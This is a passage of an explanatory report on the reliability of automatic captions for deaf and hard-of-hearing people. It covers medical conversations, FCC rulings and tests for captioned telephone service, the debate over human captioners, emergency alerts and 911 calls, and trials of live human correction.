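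The wording of a follow-up question also affects whether a caption error is caught. Suppose a pharmacist says "fifteen milligrams" and the caption shows "fifty". If the patient asks, "Could you repeat that?", the software may show "fifty" again, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Asking "Did you say fifty, five zero?" lets the pharmacist hear the error. A patient who doesn't speak can type the number and show it.

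Looking at the speaker can help a reader notice an "uh-uh" missing from the captions or see that someone is joking, but not when the speaker is wearing a mask or has the camera off. Another person can also help, as the moderator did for her colleague. Someone with both an interpreter and captions can check one against the other, since the two are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

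Typing needs no speech recognition, but it is slow. Deaf students in Rochester who did projects for local businesses relied on written notes and text messages when no interpreter was present, according to A11y Paradise, a website that summarizes accessibility research. Researchers at RIT, the university that includes the deaf institute, observed ten of these meetings, five with speech recognition and five without. They found one captioning app too complicated and time-consuming, so hearing business owners dictated messages into WhatsApp instead. Dictating a message is slower than live captioning, but the speaker can read and correct the text before sending it.

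All these repairs depend on somebody suspecting a mistake. The clerk in the license experiment could ask as many questions as she liked, and the task involved names, numbers and addresses, which people should check. The forms completed while the speaker could not see the captions still had an average of 3.6 mistakes.

### Why small studies miss rare harm

Even if Hughes and colleagues had looked for serious misunderstandings, 29 appointments would have been too few to rule them out. If one appointment in 20 led to a serious misunderstanding, the chance of seeing none in 29 would be 0.95^29, or about 23%. If the rate were one in 100, the chance would be about 75%. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 appointments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misunderstanding that happens once in 1,000. These calculations treat every appointment as independent, but the same ten people account for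 all 29, so they probably overstate how much the study could detect.

A large hospital could quickly reach 1,000 captioned conversations, so even a rate of one failure per 1,000 conversations could matter. Small studies are better at finding common problems, such as distracting text, and at showing that a particular kind of failure can happen, but they can't rule out rare failures.

Participants in mock appointments may check the captions less than they would for a real prescription, because a mistake about the drug can't harm them. Or they may check more, because they know that the researchers are interested in the captions. Researchers can safely plant caption errors in a simulation, but Hughes and colleagues did not do this.

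Volunteers may not resemble the patients at greatest risk. Seven of the ten in Michigan had used captions before, and experienced caption users may be better at spotting errors. All ten wore hearing aids or implants, so some could probably check the captions against what they heard, unlike patients with no usable hearing.

Real appointments could provide better evidence without putting patients at extra risk. At the end of a captioned visit, the doctor could ask the patient to say or write down the name of each drug, the dose and what to do next, then correct any mistakes before the patient went home. Comparing the answers with a recording would show whether each misunderstanding came from the captions, the patient's memory or a poor explanation. Asking hearing patients the same questions would give a baseline.

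## The record of automatic captions on telephone calls

Captioned telephone calls involve far more captioning than any study in a clinic or classroom. Americans used about 362 million minutes of internet-based captioned calling in 2017, up from 29 million in 2011, according to the Federal Register (2018), the US government's official journal. Since 2020, software has been replacing human captioners on some of these calls, under public rules that require companies to file evidence with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The filings contain plenty of data on speed, cost and average accuracy, but very little on whether captions misled anyone.

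### How a captioned call works and who pays

Captioned telephone service is for people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the phone. The user talks directly to the other person, listens with whatever hearing they have, and reads captions of the other person's words on a special phone, a computer or an app.

The FCC lets providers produce the captions in three ways. A communications assistant can repeat the other person's words into speech recognition software, with a limited chance to correct the result. A stenographer can type the words. Or the software can caption the other person's voice directly, with nobody checking the text.

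Users pay nothing for the captions. Providers bill a federal fund for each minute, and phone companies and their customers pay into the fund. In 2017–18 the fund paid $1.9467 a minute, about 58% more than the providers' average expenses. At that rate, 362 million minutes would cost about $705 million. The FCC worried that this rate encouraged providers to sign up people who didn't need captions, and cut it to $1.75 and then $1.58.

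The Americans with Disabilities Act requires functional equivalence, a phone service comparable to the one hearing people have. It also requires the FCC to provide this "in the most efficient manner". Both supporters and opponents of automatic captions can therefore cite the law.

### The 2018 ruling

In June 2018, the FCC ruled that the fund could pay for captions produced entirely by software. The table summarizes the FCC's reasons and a complication for each.

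| Benefit | The FCC's reasoning | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Captions can appear almost as the person speaks | Very fast captions may contain more errors |
| Accuracy | Recognizers had improved enough to replace a human | The FCC had no numerical standard for comparing them |
| Reliability | A storm that closes a call center doesn't stop the captions | The captions depend on the software supplier's servers |
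| Privacy | No stranger listens to the call | Companies may want recordings to train their software |
| Cost | The provider needs far fewer staff | The fund saves money only if the FCC lowers the rate |

The FCC's chairman later made much the same case in a letter to a senator, writing that software could improve speed, accuracy, reliability and privacy.

The ruling did not force providers to drop human captioners, and each company still had to apply for approval. But FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel called the approach "backwards". According to Hearing Review's *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning* (2018), there was no common standard for caption quality, so it was unclear how anyone would judge the software's accuracy or timing.

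### The early MITRE tests

Before the ruling, the FCC had hired MITRE, which runs a federally funded research center, to test automatic captions. Critics of the ruling thought these tests were too weak to support it. In a letter to the FCC, the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), which includes disability and veterans' organizations and industry associations, listed their main faults:

- MITRE used a small, unrepresentative group of users and a narrow range of topics.
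- The calls did not take place in real time, had good sound and included only men's voices.
- The scoring counted only misspelled and missing words.
- No outside experts had reviewed the results.

The coalition took most of this list from a 2017 letter by lawyers for CaptionCall, which employed human captioners and so had a commercial reason to object. But the faults would matter whoever pointed them out. Many users are older people who want to talk to their grandchildren, and a test with only men's voices doesn't measure how well software captions children's speech.

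According to Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition*, the coalition also complained that MITRE had tested different technologies by different methods. If so, the results couldn't show whether software captioned calls better or worse than a human.

The Clear2Connect Coalition pointed out that, after the second round of tests, MITRE recommended more research into whether software could match the usability and effectiveness of the existing service. The FCC's Disability Advisory Committee asked for larger and more representative samples in future tests, and for research into how long a delay has to be before it harms understanding.

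### Laboratory results for the approved companies

MITRE also runs the FCC's National Test Lab, which tested companies that applied to use automatic captions. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) approved software captions from the company ClearCaptions and includes results for four applicants. For ClearCaptions, the lab used five call scripts and reported the median word error rate in each scenario.

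| Captions | WER in the best scenario | WER in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| MachineGenius, software | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| ClearCaptions, software | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| InnoCaption, software | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Clarity, software | 6.3% | 35.9% |
| Human-assisted, average of providers | 8.9% | 19.5% |

ClearCaptions' software was also faster. Its median delay was between 2.8 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario, compared with an average of 5.2 to 17.8 seconds for human-assisted services.

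These results support the FCC's claims about speed and average accuracy much better than the early tests did. However, the human-assisted figures are averages, so the best human-assisted service may have done better than the table suggests. Performance also varied widely between companies. The FCC approved Clarity's software even though its error rate in its worst scenario was nearly twice the human-assisted average.

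ClearCaptions ran its own test of 600 calls based on ten scripts, with software captioning half the calls and its communications assistants captioning the other half. The calls included four accents, static and background noise. The software was more accurate on average for nine of the ten scripts. The company estimated that software would improve accuracy on about 74% of individual calls, so the assistants would do at least as well on roughly one call in four. ClearCaptions designed the scripts to represent just over 80% of its calls, and the others may include some of the hardest to caption.

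The company also hired a consulting firm, Cositics, which counted errors that changed the meaning of a sentence.

| Average number of errors | ClearCaptions' software | Human-assisted services |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words that changed the meaning | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Wrong words that changed the meaning | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| Total | 3.01 | 5.25 |

The software made 43% fewer meaning-changing errors than the human-assisted services. Most of the difference came from missing words, which were 81% less common, while wrong words were only 24% less common. Wrong words therefore made up 89% of the software's meaning-changing errors, compared with 68% for the human-assisted services. Cositics did not separate visible errors from invisible ones. The test is good evidence that software doesn't have to make serious errors more often than people do, although the company seeking approval paid for it.

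### Conditional approvals

The FCC approved software from MachineGenius and Clarity in 2020. It approved InnoCaption's on December 11 of that year, according to the FCC's *InnoCaption Certified for Fully Automatic IP Captioned Phone Service* (2020). ClearCaptions followed in April 2021 and CaptionCall on August 31, 2021.

The FCC's *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that CaptionCall planned to start by using software only when all its communications assistants were busy. ClearCaptions planned to start the same way. This is one of the safest uses of automatic captions, since the caller would otherwise wait in a queue without captions. But ClearCaptions told the FCC it would use software on more calls as it became more comfortable with the quality.

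All these approvals were conditional. ClearCaptions' approval lasted up to two years while the FCC checked how the service worked in practice. The company had to report complaints every quarter and list software-captioned calls separately, and the FCC could make unannounced visits.

Complaints are a poor way to find the errors that mislead people most. A caller who reads a believable but wrong appointment time has no reason to complain during the call. If they arrive at the wrong time, they may blame the clinic or their own memory.

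Privacy rules bar providers from keeping the audio or captions after a call ends, which makes these errors harder to find later. Users can save the captions on their own devices, but they can't check them without a recording of the speech. The rules protect people discussing their health or money, but also prevent the FCC from measuring errors in a sample of ordinary calls.

ClearCaptions had to meet vague standards. Captions had to be "verbatim", with competent spelling and grammar, but no rule limited the number of errors. The FCC also applied an old typing standard of 60 words a minute. At that speed, captioning one minute of speech at 150 words a minute would take two and a half minutes. A separate rule required captions to keep up with the speaker but set no maximum delay.

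### Separate pay for people and software

If the fund pays providers the same rate for every minute, a provider that replaces its captioners with cheaper software keeps the savings. In July 2024, the FCC set separate rates to keep human captioners available. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists the rates for the then-current fund year as $1.40 a minute for human-assisted captions, plus a possible supplement, and $1.05 a minute for captions made by software alone.

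A provider now loses 35 cents of income for each minute it moves from a human to software, so it gains only if its costs fall by more than that. For the fund, human assistance adds $3.50 to the cost of a ten-minute call, which is small compared with the $125 minimum for an hour of remote CART. But at the 2017 volume of 362 million minutes, using humans instead of software on every call would cost about $127 million more a year.

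The rates depend on how a provider makes its captions, not on their quality. A company that meets the minimum standards earns the same for a minute of captions that misstates a dose of medicine as for a minute without errors.

### The case for switching to a human

In May 2024, the consumer groups TDIforAccess, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America asked the FCC to require every captioned phone service to offer a human captioner. They argued in their joint *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024) that callers should be able to choose a human captioner at the start of a call or switch to one if the software fails. They also asked the FCC to stop approving software-only providers until it had made this rule.

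Their main argument is that good average performance doesn't help callers whose conversations the software transcribes badly, for example because of an accent or noise. A caller who finds that the software can't transcribe their doctor's speech can change providers later, but not during the call. Some people can't change because a prison or emergency shelter has chosen the provider for them.

Three large providers (CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay, and Ultratec with its partner CapTel) supported letting users switch. CaptionCall also offered to explore selling human captioning to companies without their own captioners, which means it could profit from such a rule.

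TDIforAccess and the other groups also describe objections from two other companies. Nagish, since renamed Rylo, reported average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests. It argued that callers could already choose between providers, and that building call centers and training captioners would be expensive.

ClearCaptions, which has human captioners, agreed that software alone wasn't ready for every call, but it preferred to use its own AI to determine when to bring in a human. It thought callers might find the choice confusing and wouldn't know which method would work better. It also considered the petition a late attempt to reopen the 2018 ruling.

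The groups called it offensive to suggest that users couldn't decide when they needed help. Yet in 2019 all three had signed the Clear2Connect letter, arguing that most users were unlikely to appreciate the difference between software and human captions. The positions are compatible if the earlier problem was that users didn't know they had a choice. A clearly labeled button would fix that, but callers would still have to judge when to press it.

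### Can users tell when captions fail?

The groups say that users are best placed to notice a failure because they are the ones trying to follow the captions. This is true of visible errors, but an invisible error gives a caller who relies on the text no reason to ask for a human.

A switch could still reduce invisible errors, because a bad line or heavy background noise tends to cause both visible and invisible ones. A caller who sees garbled captions therefore has reason to suspect that other captions may be wrong too. Suppose the other person speaks 1,500 words on a noisy line, the software gets 20% of them wrong, and 2% of the errors are invisible. The table shows how many misleading errors the caller would receive.

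| What the caller does | Misleading errors |
|---|---|
| Stays with the software | 1,500 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 6 |
| Switches after 300 words to a human with half the error rate | 300 × 0.20 × 0.02 + 1,200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 3.6 |

The example assumes that the human makes fewer errors than the software and that the same share of errors is invisible to the reader. Those assumptions may hold on a noisy line, but in the Cositics test the human-assisted services averaged more meaning-changing errors than the software. On a clear call, switching to a human-assisted service might make no difference or might increase the number of misleading captions.

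Software can probably detect static or an unfamiliar accent, but ClearCaptions' alternative also has a weakness, because the software's confidence scores do not reliably show which words are wrong.

Choosing a human captioner at the start of a call doesn't require anyone to notice an error. A caller expecting test results from a doctor with a strong accent could ask for one before the doctor speaks. For misleading captions, this option may be the more useful half of the groups' proposal, at least when the human is likely to be more accurate.

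The groups also expect switching to produce useful data on when software fails. It would, but like complaints, the data would mostly cover failures that callers can see.

### The search for a standard

The US Government Accountability Office urged the FCC to set performance goals for relay services in 2015, and the FCC proposed measures for captioned calls in 2020. But captioned phone services still had no standard for accuracy, delay or overall effectiveness in June 2024, when MITRE's working group published a report with six recommendations.

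| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Begin writing formal standards through an accredited standards organization | Unanimous |
| Keep refining the measures as technology improves | Unanimous |
| Adopt an open, repeatable testing procedure | Unanimous |
| Use it to measure WER and delay, and to survey punctuation and non-speech information | Strong |
| Share research plans and results | No consensus on how |
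| Do more research and set thresholds that apply equally to people and software | Unanimous |

The proposed testing procedure would fix most of the faults that critics found in MITRE's early work. Testers would send unscripted conversations through the telephone network. The speakers would include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. The mix of topics would match real calls, with extra weight on rare but important ones such as emergencies. Testers would keep the recordings secret until they retired them, so that companies couldn't prepare for the test. They would publish the margin of error with the results.

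However, the privacy rules that prevent checks on real calls also make it difficult to know what a typical call is like. The procedure would also rely on word error rate (WER) for now, despite the measure's weaknesses.

The members all agreed that the quality needed for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today". They wanted the FCC to base its standards on what is feasible and keep reassessing them. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning warned against making the lowest achievable accuracy the minimum requirement, because many people need higher accuracy.

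The group had not surveyed a large sample of users, which it called "a significant weakness" in its report. So it couldn't say how much accuracy callers need or how much delay they can accept. Both may differ between a chat with a grandchild and a discussion about medication. In January 2026, more than seven years after the ruling, the FCC was still developing numerical standards for captioned calls.

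### Should text relay keep a human option?

The January 2026 notice, FCC 26-4, raises the dispute over human captioners again, this time for text relay, a service for people who type their side of a phone call and read the reply. Traditionally, a communications assistant read the typed words aloud and typed the answer. In late 2024, the FCC approved two services, from InnoCaption and Nagish, that use software for both tasks. The notice names only T-Mobile as still offering text relay with a human assistant.

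The FCC asks whether it should act to keep human-assisted text relay available. It could require every provider to include a human option, or rely on users to choose between providers. The 2024 dispute involved much the same alternatives, and the FCC's notice cites that petition as a parallel. But the question covers only text relay, so a human option there would not give captioned phone users the right to switch.

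The notice says that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning" and cites laboratory tests of later applicants. The FCC had said in its 2024 order on pay that human captioners might improve accuracy on a substantial portion of calls. Both statements can be true if software is better on average but worse on difficult calls.

The case for a human option may be stronger for text relay than for captioned phones. The FCC believes that most captioned phone users combine captions with some hearing, while most text relay users depend on the text alone and so are less likely to catch errors that the text doesn't reveal. It therefore asks whether text relay should have a stricter accuracy standard. But users who are less able to notice errors are also less able to tell when to request a human, whereas a stricter standard would help them even when they don't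 notice an error.

Other questions in the notice are who should test the services, whether to publish the scores, and whether to withhold pay from companies that perform badly. Linking pay to quality would give providers a reason to improve, which the current rates do not. But if quality were measured by WER, providers could earn the money by fixing harmless errors.

The FCC is concerned that providers offering both text relay and software captions in one app could bill captioned calls as text relay or steer users toward it. Text relay pays providers $2.197 a minute, more than twice the rate for software captions, even though both may use the same speech recognizer.

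In video relay, an interpreter voices what a deaf caller signs. The FCC suggests captioning the interpreter's speech so that the caller can check it. A caller who signs "Thursday" and sees "Tuesday" could correct the mistake immediately. But the error might be in the caption, and the caller would then be correcting an interpreter who had said the right day.

Comments on the notice were due by April 16, 2026, and replies by May 18 (Federal Register, 2026). The notice does not require any provider to offer a human captioner.

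## Warnings, alarms and emergency calls

In an emergency, a caption reader may have only seconds to act and no chance to ask anyone to repeat a word. These invented examples show how captions and sound alerts could fail in four situations.

| Situation | What happens | What the reader gets | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker warning | "This is not a drill. Use the north stairs." | "This is a drill. Use the north stairs." | The reader finishes an email before leaving |
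| Live emergency news | "Leave by 4:15 if you live south of Alder Street." | "Leave by 4:50 if you live south of Elder Street." | The reader leaves late, or not at all |
| Alarm | A smoke alarm sounds in the hall | Nothing | The reader stays asleep |
| Emergency call | The operator mishears the address and asks, "Fourteen Mill Road?" | "Forty Mill Road?" | The caller says yes, and the ambulance goes to number 14 |

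All three wrong captions were plausible. The last is especially awkward because repeating a detail is normally a good way to catch a mistake. The operator repeated the address with the wrong number, but the caption showed the caller the right one.

### A warning in the room

Captions can't help with a sudden warning unless they are already running and the person is looking at them. Some phones can vibrate when someone says their owner's name. This might work if a colleague shouts "Maria, get out!", but a loudspeaker announcement to everyone is unlikely to include her name.

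Loudspeaker announcements in stations and large buildings often echo, and the phone may be far from the loudspeaker. The systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested did badly on distant speech when other people were talking. A loud announcement might be easier to recognize than those recordings, but echoes and a ringing alarm could make it harder.

Place names are another problem. Google's Live Transcribe, a phone app that captions nearby speech, lets users add uncommon words to its vocabulary. Someone could add the names of streets and exits near their office, but probably wouldn't for every station they visit.

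Delay matters most when the danger is close. If a friend shouts "Car!" and the caption takes two seconds to appear, a car moving at 30 miles an hour will have travelled 88 feet and may hit the person before they can read the warning. A friend's hand on the shoulder is a much better warning in this situation than even a perfectly accurate caption.

### Emergency news on live television

US broadcasters that give emergency information aloud must also make it visible, in captions or by another method such as text scrolling across the screen. The FCC applies this rule to details such as evacuation orders, road closures and shelters. Captions and other emergency text on the screen must not cover each other.

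Text that a station prepares from an official written warning doesn't depend on speech recognition. But live reporters add details that may not be in that text, and automatic captions can easily get them wrong. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Deepgram's system got 81% of names right. If it did equally well on street names and each error were independent, the chance of getting three street names right would be about 53% (0.81³). A viewer may need only one of those names, but can't tell which, if any, are wrong.

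News programs repeat warnings, which gives viewers another chance to notice a mistake in the captions. If the captions show "Alder Street" once and "Elder Street" the next time, a viewer has a reason to check. But the recognizer may make the same mistake every time if the name isn't in its vocabulary.

Late captions can also appear alongside the wrong picture. Suppose a forecaster points at a county on a map and says, "People here need to shelter now." Thompson and colleagues measured an average delay of 8.5 seconds in television captions, so the screen might show a different county by the time the words appear. The forecaster could prevent this confusion by naming the county as well as pointing at it.

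In 2019, a group of consumer organizations petitioned the FCC to set measurable standards for live television captions and to address the use of speech recognition. Viewers, like users of captioned calls, mostly complain about errors they can see.

### What makers' warnings achieve

Apple warns that its Live Captions feature may vary in accuracy and "shouldn't be relied upon in high-risk or emergency situations". Apple puts this notice near the top of the page in its guide to the Vision Pro headset. It puts a similar notice in a footnote on a page promoting its products to older adults, far below the description of captions for phone calls and conversations.

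Google's help pages for two similar features have no such warning. The only usage limit in *Use Live Transcribe* concerns a US health privacy law. According to *Live Caption*, which covers captions for calls and media, the feature works best with clear speech and little background noise, and isn't intended for calls with more than one other person. It also turns off in battery saver mode, so someone trying to make a phone last through a power cut could lose their captions.

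Some companies promote captions for emergencies. Rogervoice, a captioned calling app, advertises live captions for emergency calls. Its captions may not be more accurate than Apple's. None of these notices includes an error rate, and the companies may disagree about what they should promise.

Before an emergency, a warning about live captions might persuade someone to buy a flashing smoke alarm or find out whether the local emergency center accepts texts. During an emergency, it does little to help a person who has no other way to understand what people are saying. A deaf traveler alone on a station platform would be right to read the captions despite Apple's notice.

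How that traveler should respond depends on what the caption says. If it reads "Leave the station", it may be sensible to leave even if the caption is probably wrong, because leaving unnecessarily might mean missing a train, while staying could be fatal. A reassuring caption such as "This is a drill" deserves more caution, because wrongly believing it could be much worse than checking. To check, the traveler could look at what other people are doing or show someone a typed question.

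If there is a gunman or toxic smoke outside a station, the announcement may be "Do not leave the station", and a caption that drops "not" would send a deaf or hard-of-hearing traveler toward the danger. A general notice about caption accuracy wouldn't help the traveler decide whether to stay or leave, but staff with a written sign would.

### Phones that listen for alarms

Phones can also listen for sounds other than speech. Apple's Sound Recognition can identify 15 kinds of sound, and users can train it to recognize others, such as a particular alarm or doorbell. Google's *Sound Notifications* describes a similar feature that listens for smoke alarms, sirens, crying babies and other sounds, and vibrates the phone or flashes its camera light when it detects one. In Android 16, the feature groups smoke alarms, sirens and shouting under "Emergency sounds", according to AbilityNet's *How to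 receive alerts when important sounds are detected around you*.

Apple tells users not to rely on Sound Recognition in emergencies or where they could be harmed, which is when recognizing a smoke alarm matters most. Google's help page has no equivalent warning, but it suggests putting the phone in the middle of the room, keeping pillows and books away from it, and turning down loud sounds such as the television.

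Those instructions are hard to follow at night. A sleeping person is more likely to feel a phone vibrate under the pillow, but the pillow may muffle the alarm. A phone in the middle of the room may pick up the alarm clearly but fail to wake anyone. A device that picks up sound in one place and vibrates in another would avoid this problem.

Google's smart speakers can detect the sound of a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm and send a notification to the owner's phone. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* recommends keeping the speaker in the same room as the alarm, or at least with no wall, door or furniture in between. The feature requires a paid subscription. It detects only the sound of the alarm, not smoke itself, so it doesn't replace an alarm system.

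Apple's and Google's instructions give no rates for missed alarms or false alerts. Reducing one rate often increases the other. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer smoke alarms but might react to a beeping microwave.

Even rare false alerts could greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose a phone gives one false smoke alert a month and the smoke alarm sounds for a real fire once in ten years. The owner would get 120 false alerts for every real one. That might be acceptable if checking only means looking into the kitchen, but the owner could also start to ignore the alerts or turn them off.

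A phone's alert helps only if the smoke alarm sounds, the phone recognizes it and the owner notices the alert, so the chances of failure add up. To take invented figures, if the phone recognizes 95% of alarms and its owner notices 90% of its alerts, the owner gets the message only about 86% of the time, even if the smoke alarm never fails. Owners can do a rough test by putting the phone where they normally keep it at night, closing the bedroom door and having someone press the smoke alarm's test button. One failure would be a good reason not to depend on the phone, but a few successful tests wouldn't prove that it's reliable.

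### How a captioned call reaches 911

An ordinary call to 911, the US emergency number, goes automatically to the nearest emergency call center (Analouei, 2023). Captioned calls can work differently, and some phones that normally show captions don't show them on 911 calls. The table is based on Hamilton CapTel's *Emergency Calling 911 Info*, last updated in March 2022.

| Hamilton CapTel device | Captions on a 911 call |
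|---|---|
| One-line phone | No normal captions. On a traditional landline, the operator may be able to type instructions |
| Two-line phone | Normal captions on a traditional landline. They may not work with internet phone service |
| Internet-based phone | Normal captions if the internet is working |
| Mobile or web app | Captions over the internet, with possible delays and problems with location |

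On phones with normal captions, captions also have to be turned on. Someone who uses captions every day on a one-line phone might find out only during an emergency that the captions are missing. The operator would still hear everything the caller said.

Hamilton CapTel recommends calling 911 directly from a landline or with a mobile phone's normal calling service. It can't assure app users that captioning won't slow the response. InnoCaption considers a landline the most reliable choice. A caller who can speak but can't hear the operator could still give the address, describe the emergency and stay on the line. Help might arrive even if the caller understood nothing the operator said, but the caller could miss an instruction such as "Don't move him."

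Federal rules deal mainly with connecting the call and finding the caller. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency calling requirements*, a captioning company that connects the call itself must:

- answer emergency calls before other calls
- send each call to an emergency center that serves the caller's location
- provide location information and a number for calling back, with captions on the return call
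- reconnect immediately if the call drops

Captions on the return call matter because an ambulance crew that can't find the house may call back for directions. But these emergency rules set no accuracy standard for the captions.

The rules allow mobile services to use a registered address when they can't automatically provide the caller's exact location. Sorenson warns that its captioned phone service, CaptionCall, can't determine location automatically and sends the registered address instead. If someone calls from their daughter's house, the operator may see the wrong address. The caller then has to understand and answer the question "Where are you?", so a caption error could matter much more than if the location were right.

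InnoCaption sends 911 calls to a human stenographer by default, even if the caller normally uses automatic captions. The caller can switch to automatic captions during the call. According to InnoCaption's *Calling 911*, 911 calls also have priority over all others.

A human may be better at recognizing that a caption makes no sense or coping with several people shouting, but in the FCC's laboratory results, human-assisted captions were 2.4 seconds slower than ClearCaptions' software even when both were at their fastest. With that extra delay on each, ten questions from an operator would take another 24 seconds. InnoCaption's stenographers may be faster than the average human-assisted service. They may also make fewer serious mistakes, but the laboratory results can't show whether that is true on emergency calls.

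### When the call doesn't connect

According to the FCC, InnoCaption's app did not provide 911 calling from June 11 to September 5, 2014. The FCC had conditionally approved the company that May. Before launching, InnoCaption learned that its internet phone supplier couldn't route 911 calls to the right centers, but it started the service anyway. The company said it had put a notice on its website and told anyone who tried to call 911 to use the ordinary cellular network.

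InnoCaption then changed its system and issued an update, but the problems continued. In January 2015, an FCC tester called 911 three times in a row and reached a disconnected line each time. In March, about half the test calls disconnected from the emergency center. None automatically gave the center the caller's name or location. InnoCaption's chief executive said operators could get the location by pressing a key, but the operators in the test did so only when the caller told them to, which a frightened caller wouldn't know to do.

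In April, the FCC suspended InnoCaption's approval and gave the company six months to fix the service (FCC, *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Captioned Telephone Service*, 2015). According to InnoCaption's current instructions, the app automatically sends the caller's name, number and location.

This failure was unrelated to speech recognition. Better captions can't help a caller whose call never reaches an operator, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect the problem. The FCC found these faults through test calls, so they don't show that a wrong caption injured anyone.

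An injury caused by a caption error would also be hard to trace. An investigator would need to know what the operator said and what the caller read. Emergency centers commonly record calls, so the operator's words may be available. But under the privacy rules for captioned calls, the captions aren't kept after the call unless the caller saved them. A transcript made later from the recording wouldn't prove what the caller read, because the software might produce different words the second time.

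With the caller's permission, companies could save captions from 911 calls for a short time and compare them with the center's recordings. This would require an exception to current privacy rules. The comparison would reveal near misses, such as an operator repeating an instruction because the caller had misunderstood it.

### Emergency calls with no human assistant

If captions fail during an emergency call, text relay users may be unable to hear or speak to the operator. In its January 2026 notice, the FCC asks whether fully automatic relay services can ensure that users reach 911 and 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The FCC asks this while considering whether those services still need to list users' numbers in a special directory, which the FCC created partly to improve access to emergency help.

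On a crisis call, a caption error could do harm even if every practical detail is correct. If a counselor says "You are not alone" and the caption drops "not", the caller reads "You are alone". Captions also leave out the counselor's tone of voice, which might otherwise show that the words were meant kindly.

On June 9, 2026, the FCC gave Nagish, now called Rylo, five more years of approval for automatic captioned calls and text relay. The FCC's *Grant of Certification for Nagish, Inc., to Provide Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone* (2026) found that the company met the agency's minimum standards but did not describe how the company handles 911 calls.

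Rylo has no communications assistants or call centers. Federal rules allow relay services to send a 911 call to a call center if they can't confirm the caller's location, but Rylo would need another company's help to do this. The rules also require relay services to give emergency centers the communications assistant's identification number, which makes little sense for a service without assistants.

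Rylo's app listing describes its emergency calling as "similar to, but not the same as" calling 911 from a landline.

Like Rylo, T-Mobile warns users that emergency calls through its relay service may not work in the same way as traditional 911 calls. T-Mobile's service uses human assistants, who might prevent some misunderstandings, but it still has to connect the call and send the right location.

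### Help that doesn't depend on captions

Written alerts avoid speech recognition errors because an official writes the street names and times, though the official can still make a mistake. US authorities can send these alerts to phones in an affected area, and the phones vibrate as well as making a sound. The alerts don't cover a fire in one building or a last-minute platform announcement.

Flashing and vibrating alarms are better suited to a fire at home because a smoke detector can trigger them directly, without a phone having to recognize a sound first. A bed shaker can be useful because a flashing light may not wake someone who is asleep, but neither device shows which exit is safe.

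Texting 911 lets the caller and the operator communicate in writing. An emergency center has to request the service, and mobile carriers must then start delivering texts to it within six months, according to the National Association of the Deaf's *Access to 911 Emergency Services*. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on the US government's 911 website, cites 2021 data showing that more than half of centers could receive texts, with large differences between states. Deaf people therefore need to check in advance whether their local center accepts texts.

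Real-time text is another option if the caller's device and the emergency service both support it. Each letter appears as the sender types it, so the operator can start reading "fire at 14 Mill" before the caller has finished the address. But typing may be difficult for someone who is injured.

Software can also speak for the caller. Police Magazine (2019) reported that Google was adding "Medical", "Fire" and "Police" buttons to emergency calls on its Pixel phones. When the caller presses one, the phone reads out to the operator what kind of help the caller needs and where they are. The caller doesn't have to speak or type, but still needs captions or another method to understand the operator's questions.

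All these phone services need a working connection. A mobile phone without a service plan can still call 911, but the center doesn't receive its location and can't call it back. An old phone kept for emergencies is therefore a poor backup for a deaf person, who may not hear the operator ask for the address.

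## Trials of human correction, speaker adaptation and other safeguards

A safeguard may miss a caption error, fix it too late or replace it with another. Researchers have tested most safeguards on recordings, often by word error rate (WER), and only a few with deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) readers.

### Hearing people who correct captions live

Professional captioners are scarce, so in 2025 Kuhn and colleagues tested whether untrained people could correct automatic captions as they appeared. The 75 participants were all hearing, and most were computer science students. Sixty worked in groups of three to correct the captions of a ten-minute German science video, and the other 15 only watched the video, for comparison.

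The automatic transcript appeared word by word in a shared document, in time with the sound. Each editor's changes had their own color, and nobody could pause the video. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work.

| How the group worked | WER after correction |
|---|---|
| Everyone corrected everything | 6.2% |
| The second and third editors heard the sound 10 and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
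| Editors took turns correcting short passages | 6.3% |
| Two took turns, and the third checked their work 10 seconds later | 5.8% |

The uncorrected transcript had a WER of 9.3%. The groups reduced this to 6.2% on average, and the differences between the four methods could be due to chance. The video had 1,381 words, so the groups started with about 128 errors and left about 86. Three people working together without a break therefore removed about four errors a minute.

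The editors could compare the text with the audio, so they had a chance to catch believable mistakes such as "fifty" for "fifteen". They also removed 23% of the punctuation errors, although the researchers had told them to ignore punctuation.

Correcting captions took most of the editors' attention. They rated their workload at 44 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for people who only watched. They also answered fewer questions about the video correctly (4 on average, compared with 5.5), and 33 said they couldn't follow it at all. A student who corrects captions for a deaf classmate would probably miss much of the lecture, so a college would need editors who weren't there to learn.

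The 25 DHH people in the project's focus groups valued human involvement, and one called human captioners' mistakes "forgivable". But they rated captions with other error rates, not the corrected captions themselves. The editors' error rate of 6.2% fell between a level they liked (about 5%) and one they liked less (about 10%). The trial also measured errors in the final text, not how long each mistake stayed on the screen. Correcting a dose in the captions ten seconds late improves the measured accuracy but may not help a patient who has already replied.

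Correction is less useful when the captions are very poor. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to transcribe TED talks, starting from automatic transcripts of varying quality. Editing was faster than typing from scratch only when WER was below about 30%. Workers tended to keep editing bad transcripts anyway, and many started over only when WER passed about 45%. Recognizers have improved since then, but WER can still exceed 30% for noisy conversations or deaf speakers.

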